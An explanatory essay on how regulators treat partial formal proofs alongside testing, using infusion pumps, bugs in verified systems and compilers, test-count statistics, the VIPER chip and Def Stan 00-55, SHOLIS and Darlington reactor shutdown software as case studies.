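# What counts as adequate evidence to regulators when a proof covers only part of a system

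## What a proof of one part shows, and what testing shows

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a computer program, or its design, meets a precise specification. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers and the flight controls of airliners. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test tries only one. But formal verification is slow and requires an exact specification, so engineers usually prove a few parts of a system and test the rest.

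Regulators here include certification bodies and public purchasers, such as defence ministries, that set safety standards for what they buy. They approve whole systems, which contain hardware, people and a good deal of unproved code. When a manufacturer submits a proof of one part, the regulator has to decide how far it may reduce or replace the other evidence that the rules require.

### A pump with a proved program

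An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its control program reads the dose that a nurse has entered, runs a motor, measures the volume delivered and stops the motor at the limit. Suppose the manufacturer has proved this program correct. Something close to this has happened. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes in *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* its project to develop safety models of generic pumps. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* translated the FDA's model of a pump that gives patients painkillers on request into timed automata (diagrams of states and transitions, with clocks attached) and checked it against the FDA's generic safety requirements.

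A formal proof is a mathematical or machine-checkable demonstration that a model or program satisfies a stated specification under stated assumptions. The specification states the required behaviour precisely. For the pump, it might require the program to order the motor to stop within a tenth of a second of the measured volume reaching the limit. The trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted: the compiler (which turns the program into machine instructions), the processor, the proof tool and any code the engineers have left unproved. A partial proof covers only some components, properties or operating conditions. Any proof about the pump is partial because the pump includes a motor and depends on a nurse.

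The proof does not show a regulator whether a tenth of a second is soon enough for a premature baby, whether the sensor reads accurately when there is air in the line, whether the compiler translated the program correctly, or what happens when a tired nurse enters milligrams instead of micrograms.

Many regulators ask the manufacturer to deal with all this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the idea to a British committee of the 1970s, which complained that detailed safety rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date by the time they took effect. The FDA later recommended safety cases for new,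 changed or modified infusion pumps in a notice in the Federal Register (2014). According to the guidance, as quoted in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), the manufacturer should argue from scientific evidence that the pump copes with the hazards of its intended job in the setting where people will use it.

The top-level claim has to be explicit because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) stresses, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the pump, the claim might be that on an adult ward, with trained staff, it fails to stop at the dose limit no more than once in 10,000 times. A short safety case would then break this claim down.

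| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The program orders a stop whenever the measured volume reaches the limit | Every path through the program meets the specification | Formal proof |
| A stop at that moment keeps the patient safe | The limit and the permitted delay leave a margin below a harmful dose | Hazard analysis, clinical review |
| The running machine matches the mathematical description | The compiler and processor preserve the program's meaning, and the sensor is accurate enough | Compiler tests, calibration records |
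| Nothing else in the pump defeats the stop | Keypad, alarm and motor have known failures, each with a safeguard | Bench tests, trials with nurses |
| The whole pump meets the one-in-10,000 figure | A worse pump would almost certainly have failed during the tests | A long run of realistic tests |

Real cases are far longer. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The certifying authority accepts a case if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning and no serious weakness in the evidence, which leaves a lot to judgement. Researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a calculation, but Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such proposals and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. One proposal includes an example in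 which confidence in a computation is the weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. Averaging is surely wrong here, because a flawless proof against a wrong specification establishes nothing about the patient's safety, yet the average would still be fairly high.

### Four gaps, and the bugs found in them

A system can still be unsafe after a partial proof for four reasons: the specification may be wrong, the proved model may differ from the running code, the assumptions about the system's surroundings may fail, and the proof may not cover other components. Two studies of proved software give some idea of how often this happens.

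In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read code and ran tests to find 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data in agreement across several servers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a generator of random programs, and fed its output to 11 compilers. If one compiler's version of a program printed a different result from the others', that compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose central stages have a machine-checked proof.

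IronFleet shows how a specification can fall short. Its servers discard duplicate requests, which matters if a request is a payment, for example, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the function by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not cover duplicates. This reply is not very reassuring, since it means two groups of specialists had understood the same specification differently. Chapar had a more obvious mistake. A check in a client program repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail.

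The gap between model and running code can also cause problems, because a proof concerns a mathematical object and the processor executes something else. One Verdi function, generated from proved code, exhausted its stack memory and crashed when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover the function's use of stack memory. In CompCert, the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler produced numbers that would not fit, though a later tool, the assembler, caught them. The proof tools are also part of the trusted base. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the line reporting that the prover had crashed, so it passed any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The prover crashed because the package combined a 64-bit program with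 32-bit libraries.

A mistaken assumption about the surroundings led to bugs in Chapar. The algorithms it implemented depend on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a protocol that may lose or duplicate packets. If a packet was duplicated, a user could see a reply without the request that had prompted it. If a packet was lost, users of the server it was meant for might never see the update. The equivalent for the pump would be a proof that holds only if the tube is clear, applied to a pump on a ward where tubes kink.

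Bugs have also been found in parts that nobody tried to prove. Verdi's recovery code erased the old copy of its data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. CompCert's proof did not cover its front end, which interprets the programmer's text. Yang and colleagues found six bugs there that silently produced wrong code. In one, the compiler reversed the result of comparing −1 with a value of 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded, in part, by extending the proof to cover some of the front end.

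Of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems, 11 were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, but found none. Four widely used systems without proofs had a total of 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are much larger, do more and have many more users. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle stages of CompCert after about six years of processor time, but found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested.

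The proved parts should do this well because violating a proved property takes both a programmer's mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the proof tool, that happens to hide it. In an unproved part, the programmer's mistake is enough. Three research prototypes and one compiler are a small sample, and the search concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may understate faults elsewhere in the trusted base. The pattern is still useful to a regulator, because the faulty code at the edges of the proofs typically ran to only a few hundred lines, and a test kit that Fonseca and colleagues aimed at those edges detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting layer.

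### How many tests a clean record needs

A test of the whole pump exercises the proved program along with the sensor, the keypad and the compiler's output, even if no one has specified those other parts. The difficulty is that many tests are needed.

Let p be the pump's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that it fails to stop when the volume reaches the limit. In statistical testing, engineers run many randomly chosen, realistic demands in order to estimate p. A pump passes one demand with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants to rule out pumps worse than some limit, and so requires that a pump exactly at the limit would have only a small chance, α, of a clean run:

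(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is very nearly p itself, so

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

At 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. Showing that a pump meets a limit of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands, therefore takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. A bench that can run one demand a minute would need about a month. The 99% is a property of the test, meaning that a pump exactly at the limit would pass one such campaign in a hundred.

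For machines that work continuously, the limit is a failure rate per hour. At a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), so 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires t ≈ 4.6/λ hours without a failure. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure that airliner designers work to for catastrophic failures, that is about 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both numbers from IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems. Lowering the confidence to 95% shortens the test by only about a third.

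These numbers assume a test run with no failures. If the pump fails once and the engineers fix its software, they have a new program, and the count goes back to zero unless they can show that the earlier results still apply.

John Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later tested two newer versions of CompCert on a million random programs each and found no errors. By the formula, a million tests without a failure limit the failure probability to about five in a million at 99% confidence, for programs like those Csmith generates. But in the second of those runs, GCC and Clang, two mainstream compilers without such a proof, also showed no errors, so the tests could not distinguish the proved compiler from the others.

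### What the formula takes for granted

The tests must present the pump with the same mix of demands it will meet in service, including the drugs, flow rates, half-empty batteries and keying errors. A reliability estimate from one ward may not hold on another, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, knew of no way to transfer such an estimate between environments.

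The demands must also be independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor think this assumption is unwarranted for most software, because programs store data. One of their example programs has a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs, so it works every time until then and is certain to fail on the next run. By the formula, those 65,535 successful runs would have supported a failure probability below one in 14,000. Another example program mishandles 29 February. If started in March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without fault before failing on the next leap day. Daniels and Tudor conclude that many statistical models of software reliability deserve no confidence, and they note that DO-178C, the guidance for airliner software, contains no guidance on predicting reliability from development data.

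Their examples are fair, but they show a problem with careless sampling more than with the arithmetic. A tester can count a whole treatment, from switching on to switching off, as one demand, and start each test from a randomly chosen state and date. The assumption is then easier to believe for a machine that resets between demands than for one that runs for months. No tester can sample a condition that nobody has thought of, and the date in a leap year was presumably such a condition.

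Finally, testing needs a test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether each result is right. Nobody will check 46,000 doses by hand, so the oracle is usually another program. If that program gets the dose limit wrong in the same way as the pump, more tests will not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues avoided the need for an oracle by comparing the outputs of several compilers and treating the majority result as correct, which few manufacturers can do. The oracle matters more as computing gets cheaper. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looked back over 20 years and observed that very long campaigns on simulated hardware had become feasible, so doubt was moving from the number of tests to the trustworthiness of the oracle and the test equipment.

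### Why testing cannot support the highest claims

Two papers from 1993 examined whether any method could avoid the billions of hours of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait over a million years to see it fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of expensive equipment.

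They then considered the obvious ways around this problem. One is to find and fix bugs, measure how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. They fitted such a trend to a program from an earlier experiment. Even if the trend held perfectly, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Repairs remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate less.

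Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority agree on. If the versions fail independently, the three together can be much more reliable than any one of them. But that independence needs evidence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies about three joint failures in ten billion hours. The true rate might be one in ten million hours, and a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures at either rate. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

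Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a machine receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their ten-hour target takes only about 16 months. The exception does not apply to flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. An emergency device that acts only on rare demands is easier to test, so testing can feasibly demonstrate a figure such as 10⁻⁴ per demand.

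Littlewood and Strigini came at the problem through Bayesian probability, in which evidence revises a prior belief. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. To reach even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must already have seen a billion, unless they started with a strong and justified belief in the system's reliability. A good record with earlier products does not justify such a belief. After n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Adding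 a long failure-free test to such a record helps, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude required.

They did not think that a proof could supply the missing evidence either. A proof may contain an error, and a regulator who discovered it would learn nothing from it about how often the program fails. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and somebody still has to judge how well that description matches reality. They advised designing systems so that software never needs to be so reliable, and they cited the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines set a claim limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for safety-critical software. A claim limit is the best figure that a regulator will accept, whatever the evidence. They did not propose a universal limit, and in a later account Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who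 said they had.

For the pump, the manufacturer can offer a proof that covers every input to the program but nothing outside it, and tests that cover the whole machine but cannot support a claimed failure rate below about one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that proof is evidence that a program may have no faults, whereas a test record puts a limit on how often it fails. They added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A manufacturer who offers the proof and asks to run half the tests is asking the regulator to accept the proof in place of the other half, but neither the proof nor the test record shows how much testing a proof can replace.

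## British defence equipment: the VIPER chip and the years of compulsory proof

By the early 1980s the British Ministry of Defence was worried that computer faults had killed people and would kill more. Ordinary microprocessors were part of the problem, because their makers specified them loosely and kept revising the designs, so two chips with the same part number could behave differently. The ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) in Malvern therefore designed its own processor, VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), for uses such as aircraft, reactor control and weapons. The designers kept it simple enough to reason about mathematically, with few instructions and no interrupts, and made it stop when it detected an error.

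VIPER went on sale in the late 1980s as a chip with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Avra Cohn, the Cambridge computer scientist who did the machine-checked proofs under contract, objected to such claims. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she traced this wording to a 1987 brochure from Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for the chip, and to the registration form for a symposium at RSRE itself.

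### Which links the proofs covered

RSRE described VIPER at four levels. The top level is a function that takes the contents of the memory and registers before an instruction and gives their contents afterwards. The "major-state" level splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading from memory. The block level describes units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the signals between them. The gate level is the circuit itself, which the manufacturers Marconi and Plessey worked out from the block level. A proof that the circuit meets the top-level specification needs an unbroken chain through these levels. NASA commissioned a check of that chain, and Brock and Hunt (1991) published the results as *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

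They found one complete link, between the top level and the major-state level. One of the designers had proved it by hand, but the proof was wrong. When Cohn redid the work with a theorem prover, she found that the major-state description checked whether the previous instruction was illegal, instead of the one just fetched. She corrected the description and completed the proof, published as *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987). The proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. It established little about the chip, because the same expression stands for the arithmetic unit at both levels, so the proof could be completed without examining what the unit computes.

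Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the block level. RSRE had described the blocks partly in diagrams, which she had to translate into logic with some guesswork. In her first version she swapped the names of two lines, a mistake she noticed only during a later, unsystematic inspection. She worked out what every instruction does to the block model but did not finish proving that these results match the top level. Money was short, and the theorem prover lacked a library of results about strings of bits. The designers read through her results instead and found no obvious errors.

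RSRE used simulation for the last link, from blocks to gates. Its engineers marked some inputs in each test as unknown. If the circuit still gave a definite answer, that one test covered every value those inputs could take. A set of such tests that covers all possible inputs is as good as a proof. RSRE ran more than 6,000 but never showed that they covered every case. The method could not handle the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit, so the engineers simulated four-bit slices of it and argued informally that the slices worked together. *Formal verification of VIPER's ALU* (Wong, 1993) later addressed that gap with a formal proof relating the slices to the whole unit.

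Even a complete chain of proofs would have left out some of the safety features, because the top-level specification does not cover an external reset or the halt that follows when memory fails to respond. It also does not define signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that VIPER adds two of them correctly. Brock and Hunt concluded that engineers had verified VIPER in the traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking, but not formally.

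The errors Cohn found in the specifications did not show up in the manufactured chips, so they do not mean that the chip was bad. But manufacture had begun before she started, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. A proof about a description that the factory did not use is weak evidence about the product, whether or not it reveals errors. Cohn, who said she was not an expert in reliability, guessed that a processor verified only at an abstract level was not yet significantly safer than any other in very hazardous uses.

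### The lawsuit and the argument about "proved"

Charter had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry, but sales were disappointing. In 1991 it sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging among other things that the claims of proof were a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no judge decided whether a seller may call a design "proved" when part of the argument rests on simulation and inspection. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991) saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

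Part of that disagreement was philosophical. In a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can establish how a physical machine will behave. A proof can settle a question about an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract object that satisfies its axioms by definition, but only observation can show that a machine behaves as the axioms require. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a mathematical proof of a physical device.

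Cohn agreed, and added that a proof cannot cover the designers' intentions either. It connects only a model of what they want with a model of what they have built. She still thought such proofs vital because they reveal mistakes in the design. Kershaw's foreword suggests why finding these mistakes matters even for a device that can wear out. A common protection against breakdown is to run two processors and compare their outputs, but a shared design fault can make both fail together. Checking the design therefore complements guarding against breakdown.

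Fetzer's argument is of limited use to a regulator, because it applies just as well to the calculated strength of a bridge, which inspectors accept alongside tests of the steel. It does not settle the VIPER dispute either. A gate-level design is a mathematical object, so a proof could have covered it, but RSRE did not have one. The designers later worded their claims more carefully. Pygott (1990), in *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL*, described a chain of proofs made "in an attempt" to show that implementations were correct.

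Cohn recommended that anyone who calls a device verified should state which levels the proof connects, which behaviour it leaves out and what it assumes about normal operation. A purchaser who had asked for this information in 1987 would have learned that nobody had proved anything about the gates.

### What Defence Standard 00-55 demanded

During the VIPER argument, the ministry was preparing to make formal methods compulsory for its suppliers. It released a draft of Defence Standard 00-55, on safety-critical software, in 1989. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the draft as controversial and the standard as a forum for the hopes and fears of the whole British field. The ministry issued the standard in interim form in April 1991 with a companion, 00-56, on hazard analysis. Under 00-56, suppliers identified the parts of a system that could cause an accident and gave each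 a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most critical. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, noted that the interim standard made formal methods mandatory across a large and influential industrial sector.

The standard required suppliers to write the specification, and then the design, in a formal notation. They also had to give formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code, and early drafts required such arguments even in support of an executable prototype. Testing remained compulsory. SAI Global's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)* lists the contents of the guidance issued with the standard, which include chapters on running the software in tests, on validation and on an independent safety auditor.

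The standard also proposed that a safety argument should have two legs, or self-standing lines of evidence for a claim. One leg was to be logical proof and the other statistical testing, in the hope that a weakness in one would not undermine the other. How much confidence the second leg adds is a question of probability that depends on whether both legs can fail for the same reason.

Software suppliers objected that this much formality was unrealistic with the technology of the time. The testing requirements were ambitious too. In *Testing* (1991), Martyn Ould compared them with what was then possible and challenged developers to improve their methods and tools. He worked for Praxis, a software company in Bath that soon had to meet the standard.

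### SHOLIS: proof and testing on one project

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for that operation and type of helicopter, and sounds an alarm when the readings go outside them. A missed warning could lead to the loss of an aircraft. A false alarm is also dangerous, because it could keep a helicopter from landing safely. Praxis wrote the software, and King, Hammond and colleagues described the work in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000). They believed SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 standards.

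The engineers turned more than 4,000 requirements in English into a 300-page specification, written partly in Z, a mathematical notation. They carried out about 150 proofs on the specification and design, largely by hand. Most checked that an operation has a possible result in every situation where the engineers expected it to work. Others showed that the alarm sounds when it should and stays silent otherwise.

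They wrote the program in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. A tool then generated about 9,000 statements that had to be true for the code to be correct. Some 3,100 concerned what the code does, and 5,900 run-time errors such as division by zero. Another tool proved three quarters of the 9,000 statements automatically. Engineers proved nearly all the rest interactively and justified a few informally.

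The proof was still partial. The team proved correct behaviour only for the level 4 code, after a separate analysis showed that the other code could not interfere with its data. The team also proved that the whole program was free of run-time errors, because a crash anywhere would stop the critical part. The device drivers had no formal specification. For the scheduler, which runs everything else, the team proved only selected properties because a full specification would have been too large to manage.

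King and the same colleagues had published a breakdown of faults and effort a year earlier. The last column here is the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Unit tests (single procedures) | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
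| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The remaining faults were found during other work, mainly detailed design and coding. The project took 19 person-years, so the specification proofs took about six person-months and the unit tests nearly five person-years. Each found the same share of the faults. The rows for integration and acceptance tests are based on too few faults to be very informative.

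The comparison is a fairly good answer to the suppliers' objection, at least for a program of this kind. Proof on this scale was possible and took only about 7% of the effort. But SHOLIS ran as a single process on a single processor, with a duplicate for backup, and King and colleagues did not believe they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system.

It is harder to interpret as a comparison between proof and testing. The specification proofs came first, when more faults remained, although reviewers had already checked the specification. A better comparison is with a team that wrote test cases from the same specification over the same period, with similar effort. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. In six of the 50 cases, the mathematics was correct but the text described the wrong behaviour, which the prover noticed because the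 proof required a close understanding of the text.

Code proof was at a disadvantage because most of it began after much of the unit testing was finished. The proof mainly found run-time errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances. It also found one significant bug. Once the provers had pointed it out, a developer could put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

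Proof and testing also found different faults. Unit tests exposed errors in two small but critical calculations, where the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. Many of the faults that system validation tests found came from the requirements or from their translation into Z, so a proof that the code matches the Z specification would not have revealed them.

King and colleagues did not analyse how serious the faults were, and they accepted that 330 faults from one commercial project were too few to be conclusive. The earlier breakdown also includes trivial slips that the later paper leaves out. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools and had an interest in the result. The costs are also out of date. Roderick Chapman (2016), one of the four, recalled on a mailing list that he started coding and proving SHOLIS in late 1995, on a workstation he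 thought the whole company shared.

A larger problem for a regulator is that the study measured faults found per day of work. A manager needs that figure to plan a project, but a purchaser needs to know how many faults remain and whether the proof made some tests unnecessary. SHOLIS could not settle that, because Praxis did both the proofs and the tests. The closest it came was a small check in which the team took a few faults found in unit testing and confirmed that code proof would have exposed them too.

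Praxis did let the proof replace the checks that Ada programs normally make for errors such as overflow while they run. The team switched these checks off to make the program fast enough, relying on the proof that no such error could occur. It also had to rely on the compiler, in which it had already found a bug. The engineers did all this to meet the customer's standard, but the customer inspected none of the proofs. A separate team inside Praxis reviewed the code proofs and a sample of the specification proofs, and in that sample it found only typographical errors.

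### The retreat from compulsory proof

In August 1997 the ministry replaced the interim standard with a second edition on "safety related" software. Issue 3 of 00-56, released in January 2005, moved away from mandating specific processes, as Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. Suppliers now had to justify their systems in safety cases. This gave them more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf products, whose makers had not followed the ministry's methods.

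Three months later the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete. It expected 00-56 to provide the software guidance instead, but several attempts to supply that guidance fell short, according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014). The obsolete standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, so many suppliers evidently still wanted to know what evidence would be enough, even though they had complained about being told what to do. The ministry eventually decided to reissue it.

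The 2007 edition of 00-56 kept the safety case and called for diverse evidence in it, as Menon, Hawkins and colleagues describe in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*. Under rules like these, a supplier can propose to drop a test because a proof makes it redundant, but must justify that claim. Galloway and Paige, in *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*, offer a template for such an argument and apply it to CLawZ, a set of proof tools. The purchaser then has to judge each substitution, whereas the 1991 standard required both the proof and the test.

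## Reactor protection software: Darlington, Sizewell B and the regulators' common position

While British defence suppliers were objecting to Defence Standard 00-55, nuclear regulators in Canada and Britain were deciding whether to let a computer shut down a reactor. Both asked for mathematical analysis of the code as well as tests, and the British regulator also had to quantify the result.

A shutdown system, or protection system, monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure and stops the chain reaction if any of them leaves its permitted range. Engineers call this tripping the reactor. A separate computer runs the plant, so the shutdown software is comparatively simple.

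Because the system acts only on demand, engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose a plant develops a fault that calls for a trip once a year. With a pfd of 10⁻³, the reactor will fail to trip about once in a thousand years. Adding a second system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would extend this to ten million years, if the two fail independently. Designers cannot make the system trip at the slightest doubt, because each needless trip forces the utility to start up other power stations and is itself a minor safety problem.

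### Darlington: checking finished code against tables

Darlington, a power station east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two shutdown systems. One system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator, the substance that slows neutrons. According to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1994), in *Case study*, the operator, Ontario Hydro, decided in 1982 to have computers make all the decisions in both systems, which nobody had done before in Canada.

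When the Darlington station was ready to start in the late 1980s, the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), would not yet approve its reactor protection software. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum recall in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011) that the developers had tested the software rigorously, but their requirements documents were not detailed enough. The AECB had also never assessed a computerised safety system.

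Kurt Asmis, who had directed the division responsible for accepting such software, explains the regulator's difficulty in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. The AECB knew which accidents the shutdown systems had to deal with, but it did not know how software fails, how often, or whether the usual engineering defences would help. If a containment building withstands 1.15 times its design load in a test, inspectors can expect it to withstand every smaller load. Software lacks this continuity, so correct results at two neighbouring test points do not guarantee correct results between them. Installing several copies of a program does not help, because they all contain the same mistakes, and even programs written by separate teams tend to contain related ones.

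Asmis called software testing "purely anecdotal". This is fair for test cases that an engineer picks by hand, but too harsh for statistical testing.

The AECB asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. His scheme relied on tables that give a program's outputs directly in terms of its inputs. In an invented example, the software must turn on a trip signal when pressure reaches 100 units and turn it off only when pressure has fallen to 95.

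| Pressure | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | On |
| Between 95 and 100 | Unchanged |
| 95 or less | Off |

No two rows of such a table may apply at once, and together the rows must cover every possible input. The program might reach the same result through nested tests and several intermediate variables, so an analyst works out its overall effect and writes a second table without those variables. If the programmer had typed "more than 100" where the rule needs "100 or more", the two tables would differ in their first row. A test would reveal the error only if it used a pressure of exactly 100.

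At Darlington, Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer first wrote a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do. One team of analysts then wrote a table for every subprogram in the code, and a separate team compared these tables with the description. Where the two differed mathematically, the analysts worked out whether the difference would change the system's behaviour. They then presented the results to the AECB in a walkthrough moderated by an independent consultant. The work covered all the code in both programs, and Asmis describes it as exacting and largely manual.

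This proof was done by hand, and its specification was a weak point. The engineers wrote the reference description after the code, partly from the existing design documents, so the same misunderstanding of the design could have appeared in both the description and the code. Their knowledge of reactors was the main protection against that. The tables also could not reveal faults in the compiler or the hardware. Asmis's outline of the approval process lists functional and random testing alongside inspection. Of the three, only random testing can support a figure for the probability of failure on demand.

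The AECB was satisfied that the systems would operate safely, and in 1990 it gave Darlington a provisional licence for a fixed number of years. The licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The regulator thought that judging safety after any change would be hard without repeating the whole analysis and the tests, so it told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software. The proof had made up for poor requirements documents well enough to start the plant, but the regulator accepted it as evidence only for the exact program that the analysts had examined.

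### The redesign, block by block

Ontario Hydro planned the new version of the program and its proof together. The engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables, then verified the design against the requirements and the code against the design (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012, *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*). The first shutdown system's program had about 40,000 lines, including comments, and computed 27 outputs from 84 monitored quantities.

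The main theorem compares the required behaviour with what the machine does. The requirement, REQ, is a function from the state of the plant to the action that the system should take. The real system works in three steps. Sensors turn physical quantities into numbers (IN), the software turns these into other numbers (SOF), and the output devices turn those into actions (OUT). The design is correct if

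REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first.

Proving this in one piece would have been unmanageable, so the engineers split the proof up, starting by isolating the hardware. In an example from Lawford and Wassyng, a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin becomes 3.4 volts at the sensor and then the number 2,785 in the computer. One software module converts this number back to 500 kelvin. The rest of the program can then use temperatures, as the requirements do, and a small separate proof covers the conversion.

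The engineers then cut the remaining software into more than 200 blocks, following the flow of data. For block number i they had to show that

Aᵢ ∘ REQᵢ = SOFᵢ ∘ Aᵢ₋₁

Each A translates quantities in the requirements into their counterparts in the design. The equation means that applying the requirement and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the inputs and then running the design. The output of one block is often the input to the next, so the same translation serves for both.

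Purpose-built tools turned the project's ordinary documents into statements for PVS, an automated theorem prover. The engineers verified roughly 70% of the blocks this way. For the rest, which depended on timing or on the program's main loop, they wrote careful arguments by hand. They also handled tolerances and rounding manually.

They then repeated by hand everything they had done with the tools. The regulator at Darlington gave credit for the mathematics but almost none for the automation. Lawford and Wassyng explain that regulators give little credit to a tool that could miss an error unless it has been qualified to the same level as the system it checks, and qualifying a theorem prover to the level of a reactor shutdown system would be very hard. They suggest proving each result with two different tools in future, so that no single tool has to be trustworthy.

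The tools still solved the problem that had led to the redesign, because after any change to the requirements or the design, the engineers could rerun all the tool-based proofs overnight and see from the failed proofs which changes mattered. They also proved results for ranges of constants, so they could later adjust a setting within its range without a new proof. The regulator picked a "slice" of the finished work and rechecked only that, in detail. The developers could not predict the slice, so they had to do all of the work properly.

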